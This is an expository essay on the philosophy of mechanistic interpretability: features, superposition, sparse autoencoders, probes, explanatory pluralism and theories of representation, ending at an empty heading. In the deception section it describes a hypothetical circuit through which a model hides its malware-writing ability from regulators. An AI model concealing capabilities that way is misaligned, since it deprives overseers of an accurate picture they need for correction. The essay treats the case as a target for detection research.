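# The role of philosophers in supplying concepts for machine learning and interpretability research

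## What do interpretability researchers describe, and why are their concepts unsettled?

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a trained machine-learning model produces its outputs. Most of them study neural networks, the kind of program behind today's chatbots and image classifiers. Those who work on "mechanistic" interpretability look for the causes of an output inside the network. They speak of features, circuits, representations and mechanisms, but they disagree about what several of these words mean. Some philosophers have offered to help.

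A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. Its input, such as a sentence, is represented as a list of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed coefficients, called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear rule, often one that replaces every negative result with zero. The results are the layer's activations, one for each "neuron" in the layer, and they become the input to the next layer. A language model's final output is a probability for every possible next piece of text. A training procedure sets the weights, rather than a person choosing them by hand. It starts from random values and adjusts them, over a very large number of examples, in whatever way reduces the error.

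Researchers can measure a neural network exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and alter the system at any point, which no biologist can do with a brain, yet they typically do not know how the network performs its task. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) treats this as the paradox of the field. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. The network learned to give the right answers, but researchers understood only in retrospect that it was adding by means of Fourier transforms, which turn numbers into waves. The weights together contained this method, but no single weight shows it, so an explanation needs larger units. Most of the trouble in the field concerns what those units are.

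### Directions and superposition

The usual candidate is a direction in activation space. Suppose a layer has three neurons, and their activations for a certain sentence are (3, 1, 2). Researchers can treat these numbers as the coordinates of an arrow in three-dimensional space. (Layers in large models have thousands of dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same.) Suppose they suspect that the network represents French text along the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), an arrow of length 1. To measure how strongly that direction is present, they take the dot product of the two arrows by multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results.

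3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.4

The same sum gives 0.2 for a different sentence with activations (0, 5, 0.25). By this measure, the first sentence is strongly French and the second is barely French. The information lies in a weighted combination of two neurons, so no single neuron is "the French neuron".

A neuron in the next layer computes this kind of weighted sum, so it can detect a direction in one step. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives this as one reason to expect networks to store information in directions. Older evidence comes from the vectors that language programs assign to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen".

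Neurons in real networks often respond to unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Three neurons allow only three directions at right angles to one another. According to the superposition hypothesis, neurons respond to unrelated things because a network can represent more properties than it has neurons, by using directions that are only nearly at right angles. Elhage and colleagues built a toy network that had to compress five properties into two numbers and then recover them. When the properties were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each property was absent 90 per cent of the time, it represented all five, using directions spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

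The pentagon also makes it easy to compute the errors that superposition causes. Neighbouring directions lie 72 degrees apart, and two arrows of length 1 at that angle have a dot product of 0.31. Number the properties 1 to 5 around the pentagon, and suppose only property 1 is present, at strength 1. Properties 2 and 5 then read 0.31 although they are absent, and properties 3 and 4 read −0.81. The network can remove these errors by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting anything negative to zero. If properties 1 and 3 are both present, however, each reads only 0.19, while property 2, which is absent, reads 0.62. After the subtraction, only property 2 still has a reading above zero. So superposition works only where properties seldom occur together. Larger spaces can hold far more properties, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number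 of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their result generalises from the toy model to large models. More than two years later, Sharkey and colleagues could not say whether the superposition hypothesis is true or merely useful.

### The tools

If superposition does occur, researchers cannot rely on examining neurons one at a time and have to recover the directions some other way. Many use a sparse autoencoder, a small two-layer network trained on the activations of the large one. It converts an activation vector into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, then rebuilds the original vector as a sum of directions, one for each non-zero entry. Researchers hope that each entry will stand for one intelligible property. The rebuilding is far from perfect. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output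 of a 16-million-entry autoencoder, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The entries also depend on the autoencoder's training data. Autoencoders whose training data included chats had a good entry for refusing harmful requests, which those trained only on general text mostly lacked.

A circuit is a part of the network, made of features and the weights between them, that performs a recognisable function. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues traced a circuit across four layers. One pathway responds to dog heads facing left and another to dog heads facing right. Each suppresses the other, and both feed neurons that respond to a head facing either way. To find a circuit in a language model, researchers usually pick a task, alter components one by one and keep those that affect the model's behaviour on the task. The resulting circuit can match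 the model's average behaviour on the task but poorly match its behaviour on individual examples.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a label from a network's activations, such as whether a sentence is in French. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a probe that predicts from one layer whether the model will refuse a request. A different concept, encoded earlier, may cause both the activations in that layer and the refusal.

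To find causes, researchers change activations and see how the output changes. In ablation they delete a component's contribution, typically by setting it to zero. In patching they copy activations from one run into another. For example, they might give the model "the capital of France is", insert activations from a run on "the capital of Italy is", and look for the places where the insertion turns "Paris" into "Rome". This cannot locate whatever makes the answer a city, since both prompts ask for one. In steering they add a direction to the activations while the model is writing. Adding twice the French direction to the activations (3, 1, 2) gives (4.2, 1, 3.6) and raises the reading from 3.4 to 5.4. The researchers then check whether the text comes out more French. As Joshi and colleagues note about refusal, even a clear success shows only that intervening at this place changes refusal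 under the conditions tested, not that this is *the* mechanism of refusal.

### What counts as a feature?

Each of these methods produces a mathematical object, such as a direction, a subgraph or a score. Researchers then have to say what that object is, and they most often call it a "feature". *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) calls the notion "central yet elusive". We can see how elusive it is by checking whether the neuron for cats and cars counts as a feature under each of four published definitions.

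| Source | A feature is | Is the cat-and-car neuron a feature? |
|---|---|---|
| Olah and colleagues | any function that assigns a single number to the input; in a network, a direction or a neuron | Yes, a "polysemantic" one |
| Elhage and colleagues | a property of the input to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron | No; it responds to several features |
| Bereska and Gavves | a unit of representation that does not break down into simpler independent factors | No; it mixes several |
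| Joshi and colleagues | any subspace of the space of representations | Yes, and so is a direction picked at random |

The definition of "feature" affects what it means to say that a model has a feature for deception. If any subspace counts as a feature, the claim is trivially true, and researchers still have to show that a particular subspace has to do with deception. If a feature is an irreducible unit, finding one for deception would itself be a discovery, and deception might turn out to have no unit of its own. Two laboratories could therefore report "a deception feature" and have found quite different things. Joshi and colleagues make the same complaint about "mechanism" and "circuit", and say that the ambiguity makes results hard to compare across papers.

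How researchers define "feature" also affects which results they count as problems. When they enlarge a sparse autoencoder, one entry often splits into several narrower ones. This should worry anyone looking for irreducible units, because the units found depend on the autoencoder's size. It is unsurprising if features are subspaces, since a subspace can contain smaller ones. Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers dispute whether splitting is a problem at all, and it is hard to see how another experiment could settle this while the two sides mean different things by "feature".

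Elhage and colleagues were not very confident in their definition of a feature. They first considered calling any function of the input a feature, but objected that "cat plus car" would then qualify as readily as "cat". They also considered restricting the word to properties that people can understand, but objected that a protein-folding model might detect a chemical structure that nobody yet understands. The definition they preferred is, by their own account, slightly circular. The definition is no more settled four years later. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features as directions that correspond to interpretable concepts, which brings back the restriction to what people can understand. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) matches each feature to a neuron in the autoencoder, a network that researchers add afterwards. "Feature"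 can also refer either to something inside the model or to something in the world, an ambiguity that philosophers would describe as one between vehicle and content.

### A "pre-paradigmatic" field

Researchers often call interpretability "pre-paradigmatic". The term goes back to Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. A paradigm, in Kuhn's sense, is roughly the model achievements, methods and standards that members of a mature science share and seldom argue about. Before a field has one, its members keep arguing about fundamentals. In 2020, Olah and colleagues thought this description "eerily reminiscent" of interpretability, where they saw no consensus on the objects of study, the methods or how to evaluate results. Bereska and Gavves applied the label again in 2024, citing the notion of a feature as evidence. In 2025, Sharkey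 and colleagues wrote of an "absence of paradigmatic clarity".

People in the field call it "pre-paradigmatic" because of a resemblance they noticed, but none of these works tests the label against the history of other sciences. The label also fits some parts of the field better than others. By 2025, sparse autoencoders and related methods had become the most popular way to take networks apart without labelled data, so researchers had converged somewhat on method, though little on what the method finds. The prefix "pre-" also suggests that a paradigm will come, which nobody can know.

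Sharkey and colleagues write more specifically that the field's "conceptual foundations" are not yet established. These foundations are the definitions of basic terms and the assumptions that determine what evidence would support a claim made in those terms. An ontology here is the list of kinds of things, and relations between them, that a description of a network allows. Olah and colleagues proposed one consisting of features, the weights that connect them, and the circuits they form. Other ontologies are possible. Sharkey and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders break up activations, but the mechanisms that produce the activations are in the weights, so a complete list of features might still leave out the mechanisms. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still list "the ontology question" among the field's open problems in their long survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

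### Three separate questions

Arguing that the field needs philosophers because its concepts are unsettled conflates three questions, and one can answer yes to some of them and no to others.

The disagreement over features suggests that interpretability needs conceptual work, and Sharkey and colleagues say that taking networks apart will require more conceptual clarity. But they also grant that confused concepts can be useful, and Elhage and colleagues warn against committing to a definition too early. Biology offers some support for this warning. Olah and colleagues recall that Theodor Schwann, a founder of cell theory, held in 1839 that cells form much as crystals do. He was badly wrong, but the concept of a cell survived. Some researchers have turned to what they call pragmatic interpretability, in which they judge a method by its success on measurable tasks and worry less about what the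 internal parts really are. Joshi and colleagues reply that one still needs to know when success on such a task will carry over to new conditions. That seems right, though it doesn't require a full theory of features.

Some of this conceptual work need not be philosophy. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state exactly which quantity a method estimates and which rival hypotheses the data cannot distinguish, and they take the tools for this from statistics and causal inference. Sharkey and colleagues place some of their hopes in mathematical theories of why networks generalise. Other parts look much more like philosophy, such as deciding whether an internal state represents French or merely correlates with it. Philosophers have long discussed that kind of question about human and animal minds. The two kinds of work also overlap, since Joshi and colleagues draw on the philosophers Quine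 and Davidson for the point that the same behaviour can fit several interpretations.

Even where the work is philosophical, it does not follow that philosophers should be the ones to do it. Olah and colleagues came to Kuhn through conversations with Tom McGrath, then a researcher at DeepMind. Ayonrinde wrote a philosophy of explanation for the field while at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Machine-learning researchers can evidently read and write philosophy without a philosopher's help. That does not settle whether they do it well enough alone, and Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that they would get further, and faster, with philosophers as permanent partners.

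## Why do some say that interpretability needs philosophers?

Williams and colleagues argue that experimenters rely on philosophical assumptions they may never have stated. Researchers who report that they have found a mechanism assume some view of what counts as explaining a network. If they say that a direction represents French, they assume a view of what representing is, and if they say that a model is lying, they assume something about beliefs and intentions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of the sparse autoencoder. Anyone who uses one assumes that a network stores its features as directions and that few features are active at a time, though the method can look free of theory because nobody labels its training data. Because philosophers have long studied explanation, representation and mind, Williams and colleagues expect them to help experimenters notice such assumptions and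 to suggest experiments that nobody would otherwise have run.

### How much does the argument claim?

People who say that interpretability needs philosophy could mean only that a distinction from the philosophical literature sometimes saves an experimenter from a mistake. Williams and colleagues go further. They want philosophy to be an "ongoing partner", with jointly supervised students, philosophers in residence at laboratories and jointly written papers. A still stronger claim is that philosophers should supply the field's ontology, the list of things that experimenters should look for. Williams and colleagues do not say this, and they deny that philosophy has ready-made answers to all of the field's problems.

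Their discussion of deception supports the weak claim well. Philosophers standardly define deceiving someone as intentionally causing them to form a false belief, and lying as asserting something one does not believe. A researcher who looks for activations that accompany false statements will therefore also pick up jokes, fiction, role play and honest mistakes. The definitions also refer to mental states, so detecting lies from activations requires saying what would count as a belief or an intention in a model, and philosophers have proposed criteria for belief.

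Williams and colleagues also imagine that researchers find three circuits that withhold information. One hides from regulators that a model can write malware. Another withholds the home addresses of public figures. The third withholds a diagnosis from a user with chest pain and tells them to seek emergency care. A method that looks only for withheld information would flag all three, although developers should remove only the first. The second is arguably not deception by the standard definition, since it need not lead anyone to believe something false.

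However, an experimenter could look up these definitions in an encyclopaedia, so they are a poor reason for a permanent partnership. A better reason would be cases in which a single exchange was not enough. The best examples from Williams and colleagues are the research on belief and on introspection, where experimenters changed their tests after philosophers criticised them, and philosophers then examined the new results. None of the paper's examples supports the strong claim, and its longest argument about explanation, which concerns how to divide a network into parts, counts against it.

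### What makes an explanation mechanistic?

In philosophy, a mechanism is a set of parts and activities organised so that they produce a phenomenon. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver set out an influential version of this idea in *Thinking About Mechanisms* (2000), and Craver developed it for neuroscience in *Explaining the Brain* (2007). Ayonrinde and Jaburi illustrate it with a metal rod that gets longer when heated. One could explain this by the general law that all metals expand when heated. The mechanistic explanation is that the heated atoms vibrate more vigorously, which increases the average space between them and so lengthens the rod. This shows what we would have to change to stop the rod from expanding.

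In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Kästner and Crook propose that researchers study complex AI systems as biologists study organisms. They describe three activities. In decomposition, researchers break down what a system does into simpler functions, often repeatedly. In localisation, they assign each function to a part of the system. In recomposition, they build the system back up from these functional parts. The dog-head circuit that Olah and colleagues traced has this form because particular neurons perform each of its functions.

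Kästner and Crook's example is CLIP, an image model that learned to match pictures with text from the internet. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. A method that highlights the important parts of the picture will pick out the label but won't explain why it outweighs the apple. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explains the mistake and predicts others like it. These researchers were already working the way Kästner and Crook recommend, so the example shows that the philosophers' account fits good practice, but not that anyone needed the account to do the work.

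Williams and colleagues draw two lessons from this literature. The first is that researchers should treat the study of behaviour as a complement to the study of mechanisms. Networks can perform the same task by different methods, so interpretability researchers have a reason to look inside them. But they have to know exactly which behaviour they are explaining, and odd mistakes can reveal which method a network uses. Williams and colleagues therefore want careful studies of edge cases and breakdowns as well as average scores.

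The second lesson is that there may be no single correct way to divide a network into parts. In biology, mechanisms contain other mechanisms. A neuroscientist can treat the firing of a neuron as one step in a larger process, or explain the firing itself by describing the ion channels that open and close in the neuron's membrane. Both levels are mechanistic, and which matters more depends on what the neuroscientist wants to know. Williams and colleagues cite the philosopher Sandra Mitchell and connect this with explanatory pluralism, the view that scientists often need several models of one system, each suited to a different aim. On this view, researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it helps them understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene.

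The point about levels does not establish pluralism. A body might have one correct division into organs, and each organ one correct division into cells, so there would be many levels but only one right answer at each. Pluralism also allows divisions that cut across each other, as when an economist groups a town's residents by household for one purpose and by employer for another. To reject the idea of one true decomposition, Williams and colleagues need such divisions to be legitimate for networks too, which biology cannot establish.

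### Feature splitting and the search for canonical units

They apply the argument to feature splitting, in which one autoencoder entry splits into several in a larger autoencoder. In one well-known case, an entry that responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as text, split into three. One responded to letters, one to digits and one to encoded ordinary text. If a network has exactly one correct list of features, at most one of these autoencoders can have found it, and the method gives researchers no way to tell which. If there is no such list, the two autoencoders may be describing the network at different levels of detail.

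Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested whether autoencoders find such a list in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They trained eight autoencoders, with between 768 and 98,304 entries, on the activations of one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. They also used two existing autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 2B.

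Leask and colleagues found that smaller autoencoders were incomplete. They took entries from a larger autoencoder and added them one at a time to a smaller one. If the smaller one then rebuilt the activations more accurately, the added entry supplied information it had lacked. If it rebuilt them less accurately, the entry duplicated information it already contained. Whether an entry helped depended largely on the angle between its direction and the nearest direction in the smaller autoencoder. For GPT-2, they therefore classed an entry as new if its dot product with every existing direction was below 0.7, with all directions scaled to length 1. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 entries in one autoencoder had no counterpart in the 768-entry one, including an entry that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding all 657 cut the smaller autoencoder's error by almost 10 per cent, a little over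 half of the difference in error between the two.

To test whether entries were atomic, the team trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions that the first had found in GPT-2. It rebuilt each direction from a list of 2,304 more basic ones, using about four on average. For example, it rebuilt the direction for Albert Einstein from directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. Given descriptions of the components, another language model picked the matching entry out of five candidates 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. However, the basic directions accounted for only about 55 per cent of the variation in the larger set. The result also does not show that GPT-2 itself builds its representation of Einstein from these components, because the second autoencoder was trained on the first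 one's directions and has its own sparsity rule.

Leask and colleagues use a toy example to explain why larger autoencoders form such combinations. In it, a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder could have six entries, one for each colour and each shape. A larger one could have nine, one for each coloured shape. If blue and square are perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are present at strength 1, the small autoencoder uses two entries whose strengths add up to 2. The larger one uses a single "blue square" direction, halfway between the other two, at a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Both rebuild the activations perfectly, but training penalises the total strength of the active entries, so it favours the nine-entry version even if the network itself always handles colour and shape separately.

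The two lists cut across each other, unlike cells and organs in the biological analogy. "Blue square" belongs under both "blue" and "square", so the nine entries do not fit neatly inside the six. The example is also awkward for a pluralist, because the difference between the lists comes from the penalty that researchers chose and need not reflect two good ways of seeing the network.

The results do not suggest that the entries are arbitrary. When Leask and colleagues compared autoencoders of the same size, 94 per cent of the entries had a close match. They studied only two language models and no very large autoencoders, and they remain unsure whether canonical units exist. They advise trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

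### Did the experimenters need a philosopher?

That advice is close to what a pluralist would have given them. Leask and colleagues published it in February 2025, some months before Williams and colleagues first released their argument. Their paper cites no philosophical publications. It draws on earlier work on autoencoders, including Lewis Smith's essay *The 'Strong' Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong* (2024), which it cites for the example of colours and shapes. Lee Sharkey, one of the co-authors, had led a long survey of open problems the month before. That survey contains the phrase "carving neural networks at their joints", which Williams and colleagues single out as carrying an unexamined assumption. Experimenters in this field can evidently question and test such an assumption themselves.

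Leask and colleagues concluded that autoencoders fail to find canonical units and recommended other methods to anyone who still wants to find them. Williams and colleagues instead ask whether there was ever reason to expect such units. The answer affects research, because a laboratory should keep looking for a better way to find canonical units if they probably exist, but spend the money on comparing decompositions for particular uses if they probably don't. Williams and colleagues give a reason to take seriously the possibility that networks have no canonical units, but they have no evidence that this is true.

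They concede that interpretability researchers sometimes take a pluralist attitude already. They say philosophy is valuable because it makes this attitude explicit, so that researchers can tell a real obstacle from a product of their own explanatory scheme. This is useful, and it supports the weak claim. It would support the partnership only if researchers regularly needed outside help to see such things. The example counts against the strong claim, because if the right decomposition depends on what researchers are trying to do, philosophers cannot draw up the list for them in advance.

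### Does pluralism excuse poor methods?

A critic might worry that a pluralist can defend any method. If an autoencoder gives a strange list of features, its makers can always say that the list suits some other purpose. The results from GPT-2 help show that this defence works for some cases of splitting but not for missing information. A researcher may have good reason to treat base64 as one feature or as three, but an autoencoder with no entry for "make sure" has failed anyone whose purpose involves that phrase, however coarse or fine the features they accept.

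Combined entries are harder to judge, but researchers can still test them. Suppose the training data had contained every coloured shape except blue triangles. The large autoencoder would have eight entries and no good way to describe a blue triangle, while the small one would describe it as blue and as a triangle. If the network responded to blue triangles as its separate responses to blue things and to triangles would suggest, the small autoencoder would have given the better prediction. A pluralist who judges decompositions by prediction should then prefer it for this purpose.

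Pluralism also doesn't justify accepting explanations that contradict each other. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two teams that studied networks trained on the same algorithmic task and produced seemingly valid but inconsistent mechanistic explanations of the same model. Two explanations can both be right if they describe different levels or answer different questions, but if they disagree about which steps the network performs, at least one of them is wrong, whatever its intended use.

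The danger is that researchers will choose the purpose after seeing the result. They can avoid this by stating the purpose first, as Leask and colleagues did in further experiments. In one, the team tried to predict properties of a text, such as its language, from a single autoencoder entry. Across eight datasets, they found no simple relation between the autoencoder's size and the accuracy of the prediction. In another, they deleted the entries for one concept and checked whether other concepts survived intact. Here the larger autoencoders tended to do worse. The best size depended on the task, as a pluralist would expect, but on each task some autoencoders did clearly worse than others. Williams and colleagues would have a stronger reply to the critic if they had asked researchers to fix their purposes in advance. They name the standards of understanding, prediction and intervention but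 don't say how to proceed when these conflict.

### Standards for comparing explanations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi try to supply more exact standards. In their first paper, they say an explanation belongs to mechanistic interpretability only if it meets four conditions.

- It is "model-level": it explains the probabilities that the network itself computes. Reading the reasoning that a chatbot writes out does not qualify, because that text comes from a larger system built around the network.
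- It is "ontic", meaning that it refers to things that really exist in the model. If a pen falls off a desk, "the aether pushed it" fails this condition, because there is no aether.
- It is "causal-mechanistic", so it goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps.
- It is falsifiable, so it makes predictions that could turn out wrong.

They intend the definition to mark off a field, and accept that explanations outside it can be useful. But if a network never uses "blue square" from the last example as a unit, an explanation that relies on that entry as though the network did would fail the second condition.

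Ayonrinde and Jaburi are less pluralist than Williams and colleagues. In their view, a network that generalises contains an ideal explanation of its own behaviour, its "ur-explanation", and researchers' explanations are faithful to the extent that they match it. In practice, a faithful explanation has to predict the activations at every layer as well as the final output. They defend the idea with the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, which says that scientific theories make so many successful new predictions that it would be a miracle if they were not roughly true. Similarly, an explanation that predicted a network's activations at each layer, and held up when researchers intervened, would be very unlikely to be badly wrong.

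Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique, but their argument supports this less well. Two descriptions in different terms could both predict the activations, and the success of one would not show that the other was false. They allow that the best explanation for a given person depends on that person's concepts and goals. But they still judge an explanation by how well it matches one internal structure, while Williams and colleagues tell researchers to stop judging decompositions that way. An experimenter who looked to philosophy for an ontology would get conflicting advice from these two papers, which is another difficulty for the strong claim.

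The whole field of interpretability depends on an assumption that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form is that people can understand everything important in the behaviour of an intelligence, within some class of complexity, and its weak form is that they can understand most of it. But networks may use "alien concepts", which matter to their behaviour but which no explanation could make intelligible to people. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that either form is true. They say that researchers should consider changing direction if the weak form proves false, but nobody can test it until someone defines "most" and the class of complexity, which they leave to future work.

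*Evaluating Explanations*, by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, addresses how to choose between valid explanations. It takes "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, from four traditions in the philosophy of science and defines most of them mathematically. Accuracy, for example, is the probability of the observed data if the explanation is true. Fruitfulness is the same probability for data that researchers did not have when they formed the explanation, so measuring it is like testing a model on examples held back from training.

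Another virtue, co-explanation, measures how well an explanation links observations to one another. Suppose researchers are about to try two kinds of prompt and think each has an even chance of producing an error. Under explanation A, the errors would have separate causes, so the probability of seeing both is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Under explanation B, one faulty circuit would cause both, so they occur together or not at all, and the probability of seeing both is 0.5. If both errors then occur, the two explanations gave each error the same probability, but B gave the pair twice the probability that A did. Co-explanation is the logarithm of the ratio of the joint probability to the product of the separate probabilities.

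A: log₂(0.25 / 0.25) = 0 bits

B: log₂(0.5 / 0.25) = 1 bit

They also want explanations to be "hard to vary", an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. They score an explanation by subtracting its complexity from the logarithm of its accuracy, then check whether any small edit would raise the score. If an exception adds 5 bits of complexity and raises the log accuracy by 2, researchers should leave it out. If it raises the log accuracy by 8, the score goes up, so the original explanation was not hard to vary.

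Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare four methods by these standards: clustering, sparse autoencoders, the causal analysis of circuits, and compact proofs. With compact proofs, researchers use their understanding of a network to prove a guarantee about its performance, and a better understanding should allow a shorter proof. Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge this method promising because it takes many of the virtues into account. They find that current methods often neglect simplicity, general laws and the ability to connect separate observations.

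This is more specific help than a general call for pluralism, although it will be hard to apply. Many explanations in the field, such as "this neuron detects dog heads", assign no probabilities until someone adds them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count simplicity among the most important virtues for choosing between explanations, but they give at least three measures of it: the number of things an explanation posits, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could produce it. In the example of colours and shapes, the six-entry autoencoder posits fewer features, but the nine-entry one has fewer features active on a single input, so which is simpler depends on which features we count. They list a clear definition of simplicity among the tasks that remain.

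## What is a feature, and when does a model have a belief?

To count a network's features, researchers must first decide whether a feature is something in the network or something the network responds to. They use the word both ways, sometimes in the same paper. Elhage and colleagues describe an ideal image classifier in which each neuron fires only for one visual feature, such as a left-facing curve, which is part of the image. Elsewhere they write that curve detectors appear reliably in sophisticated vision models "and so are a feature", but a curve detector is a neuron, which is part of the network.

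Philosophers would say that these are two aspects of one representation, its vehicle and its content, as Iwan Williams explains in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024). The vehicle is the thing that does the representing, and the content is what it represents. On a street map, the lines of ink are the vehicle and the streets are the content. In the classifier, the neuron is the vehicle and the curve is the content.

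The distinction separates two research questions. One is about content, such as whether a classifier represents dogs or only fluffy-looking things, and the other is about vehicles, such as whether it does so with single neurons or with directions, and in which layer. Answering one can leave the other unanswered. Researchers could precisely locate the "French" direction from the earlier example, (0.6, 0, 0.8), and still not know whether it represents French, accented letters or the subject of France.

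One reader of Williams's post replied that it is harder to avoid a subtler confusion, between features that researchers pick out by statistical patterns in the activations and features they pick out by their effect on the whole computation. Philosophers disagree about content along similar lines.

### What fixes content?

According to informational theories, a state represents whatever it carries information about, as smoke carries information about fire. This is easy to test, but it counts too many things as represented. A direction that correlates with French also correlates with accented letters and mentions of Paris, so it would represent all three. It is also hard to see how such a state could ever be wrong. If the direction gives a high reading for a Portuguese sentence, we could always say that it carries information about "French or Portuguese" and that the reading is correct.

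In other theories, what a state represents depends on how the rest of the system uses it. If later layers respond to a high reading by producing French words, the direction represents French. A high reading for a Portuguese sentence is then an error, because it leads the model to continue in the wrong language. Calling it an error requires a standard for what the system is supposed to do. For animals, many philosophers base that standard on natural selection, and for networks they can base it on training.

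Structural theories start from the example of a map, which represents a city because the distances between points on the paper match the distances between places. A network might likewise have similar activations for neighbouring cities and very different ones for distant cities. But such matches are easy to find. A ring of seven internal states could match the days of the week or the notes of a scale, so a structural theory also needs a criterion for which match counts. Williams and colleagues point out that philosophers have begun to apply structural theories to language models, and that these theories suggest different experiments from the usual search for information.

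Nicholas Shea, a philosopher at the University of London, combines these ideas. In his view, a system's internal states represent the world when they have some relation to it that the system can exploit, such as correlation or correspondence, and when they interact in internal processes that help the system perform a task. He also says that philosophers have not yet reached a strong consensus about what representation is. An experimenter therefore cannot look up the correct theory, but can test for what most of the theories require.

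### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, describes tests for whether part of a language model represents something. Suppose researchers claim that one layer represents whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Harding asks them to show that the layer's activations carry this information, that the model uses it, and that the activations could in principle misrepresent the subject's number.

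To show that the information is there, researchers need a probe that succeeds on sentences it was not trained on. The probe's error then sets a minimum on the amount of information. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, someone who has not seen the activations is missing 1 bit. The probe's average loss, a standard measure of its error, can't be lower than the uncertainty that remains once one has the activations. So if the loss is 0.3 bits, the activations carry at least this much information about number:

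1 − 0.3 = 0.7 bits

To show that a model uses this information, researchers have to reduce it, leave everything else in the activations alone, and see the output get worse in a way that the loss would explain. After "the man with the children", a model might give "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If the intervention changes this to 50 per cent each, the model was using information about grammatical number. If it changes the prediction to 99 per cent "was" and 1 per cent "were", the output may well be worse, but the model still has the number right, so the intervention has evidently disturbed something else.

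Nobody knows how the later layers read the activations, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for those layers. An intervention passes only if it makes every plausible probe for number less certain while leaving the probes for all other properties nearly unchanged. No experimenter can check every probe and every property, so Harding offers this test as an ideal that real experiments approach to different degrees. Researchers can train several probes for number and control for many other properties.

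Harding illustrates misrepresentation with an imagined case. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, wrongly judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and someone suggests that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. Researchers could test this by shifting BERT's activations until the probes classify the word as a noun, while changing as little else as possible. If BERT then rates the sentence as more likely to be grammatical, it had misrepresented the word.

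*Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts a nearly identical information condition but rejects the misrepresentation condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. Even if that is right, the misrepresentation test is worth keeping, because a successful repair is better evidence of representation than damage is. Almost any clumsy intervention will make a model's output worse, but few will correct a particular mistake.

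Harding uses the criteria to criticise a popular technique called Iterative Null Space Projection. Researchers train a linear probe for a property, delete the directions that the probe relies on, and repeat with new probes until no linear probe succeeds. If the model then performs worse, they conclude that it was using the property. Harding objects that the technique removes only what linear probes can find, and its inventors showed that a non-linear probe could still recover the property afterwards. Harding also objects that the technique can damage other information. Suppose the activations are (2, 1), one probe reads grammatical number along (1, 0), and another reads tense along (0.6, 0.8). Deleting the number direction leaves (0, 1), which lowers the tense probe's reading from 2 to 0.8.

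Tense before: 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0

Tense after: 0 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 0.8

If the model now does worse, the cause could be that it lost information about number or that its information about tense was damaged. Harding points out that such overlaps are bound to occur when there are more properties than dimensions, as the superposition hypothesis describes. Null space projection also erases all the information a linear probe can find, although reducing it partially would be enough for the test. Harding suggests instead adjusting the activations in small steps, with a penalty for any change in the other probes' predictions. She grants that null space projection can still give rough evidence that the model uses the information.

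Patching has a different weakness. Researchers who copy activations from a second sentence assume that the model represented that sentence correctly. They often have good reason to, but they can't take it for granted when they are testing whether a model misrepresents things.

### Can a probe find what a model believes?

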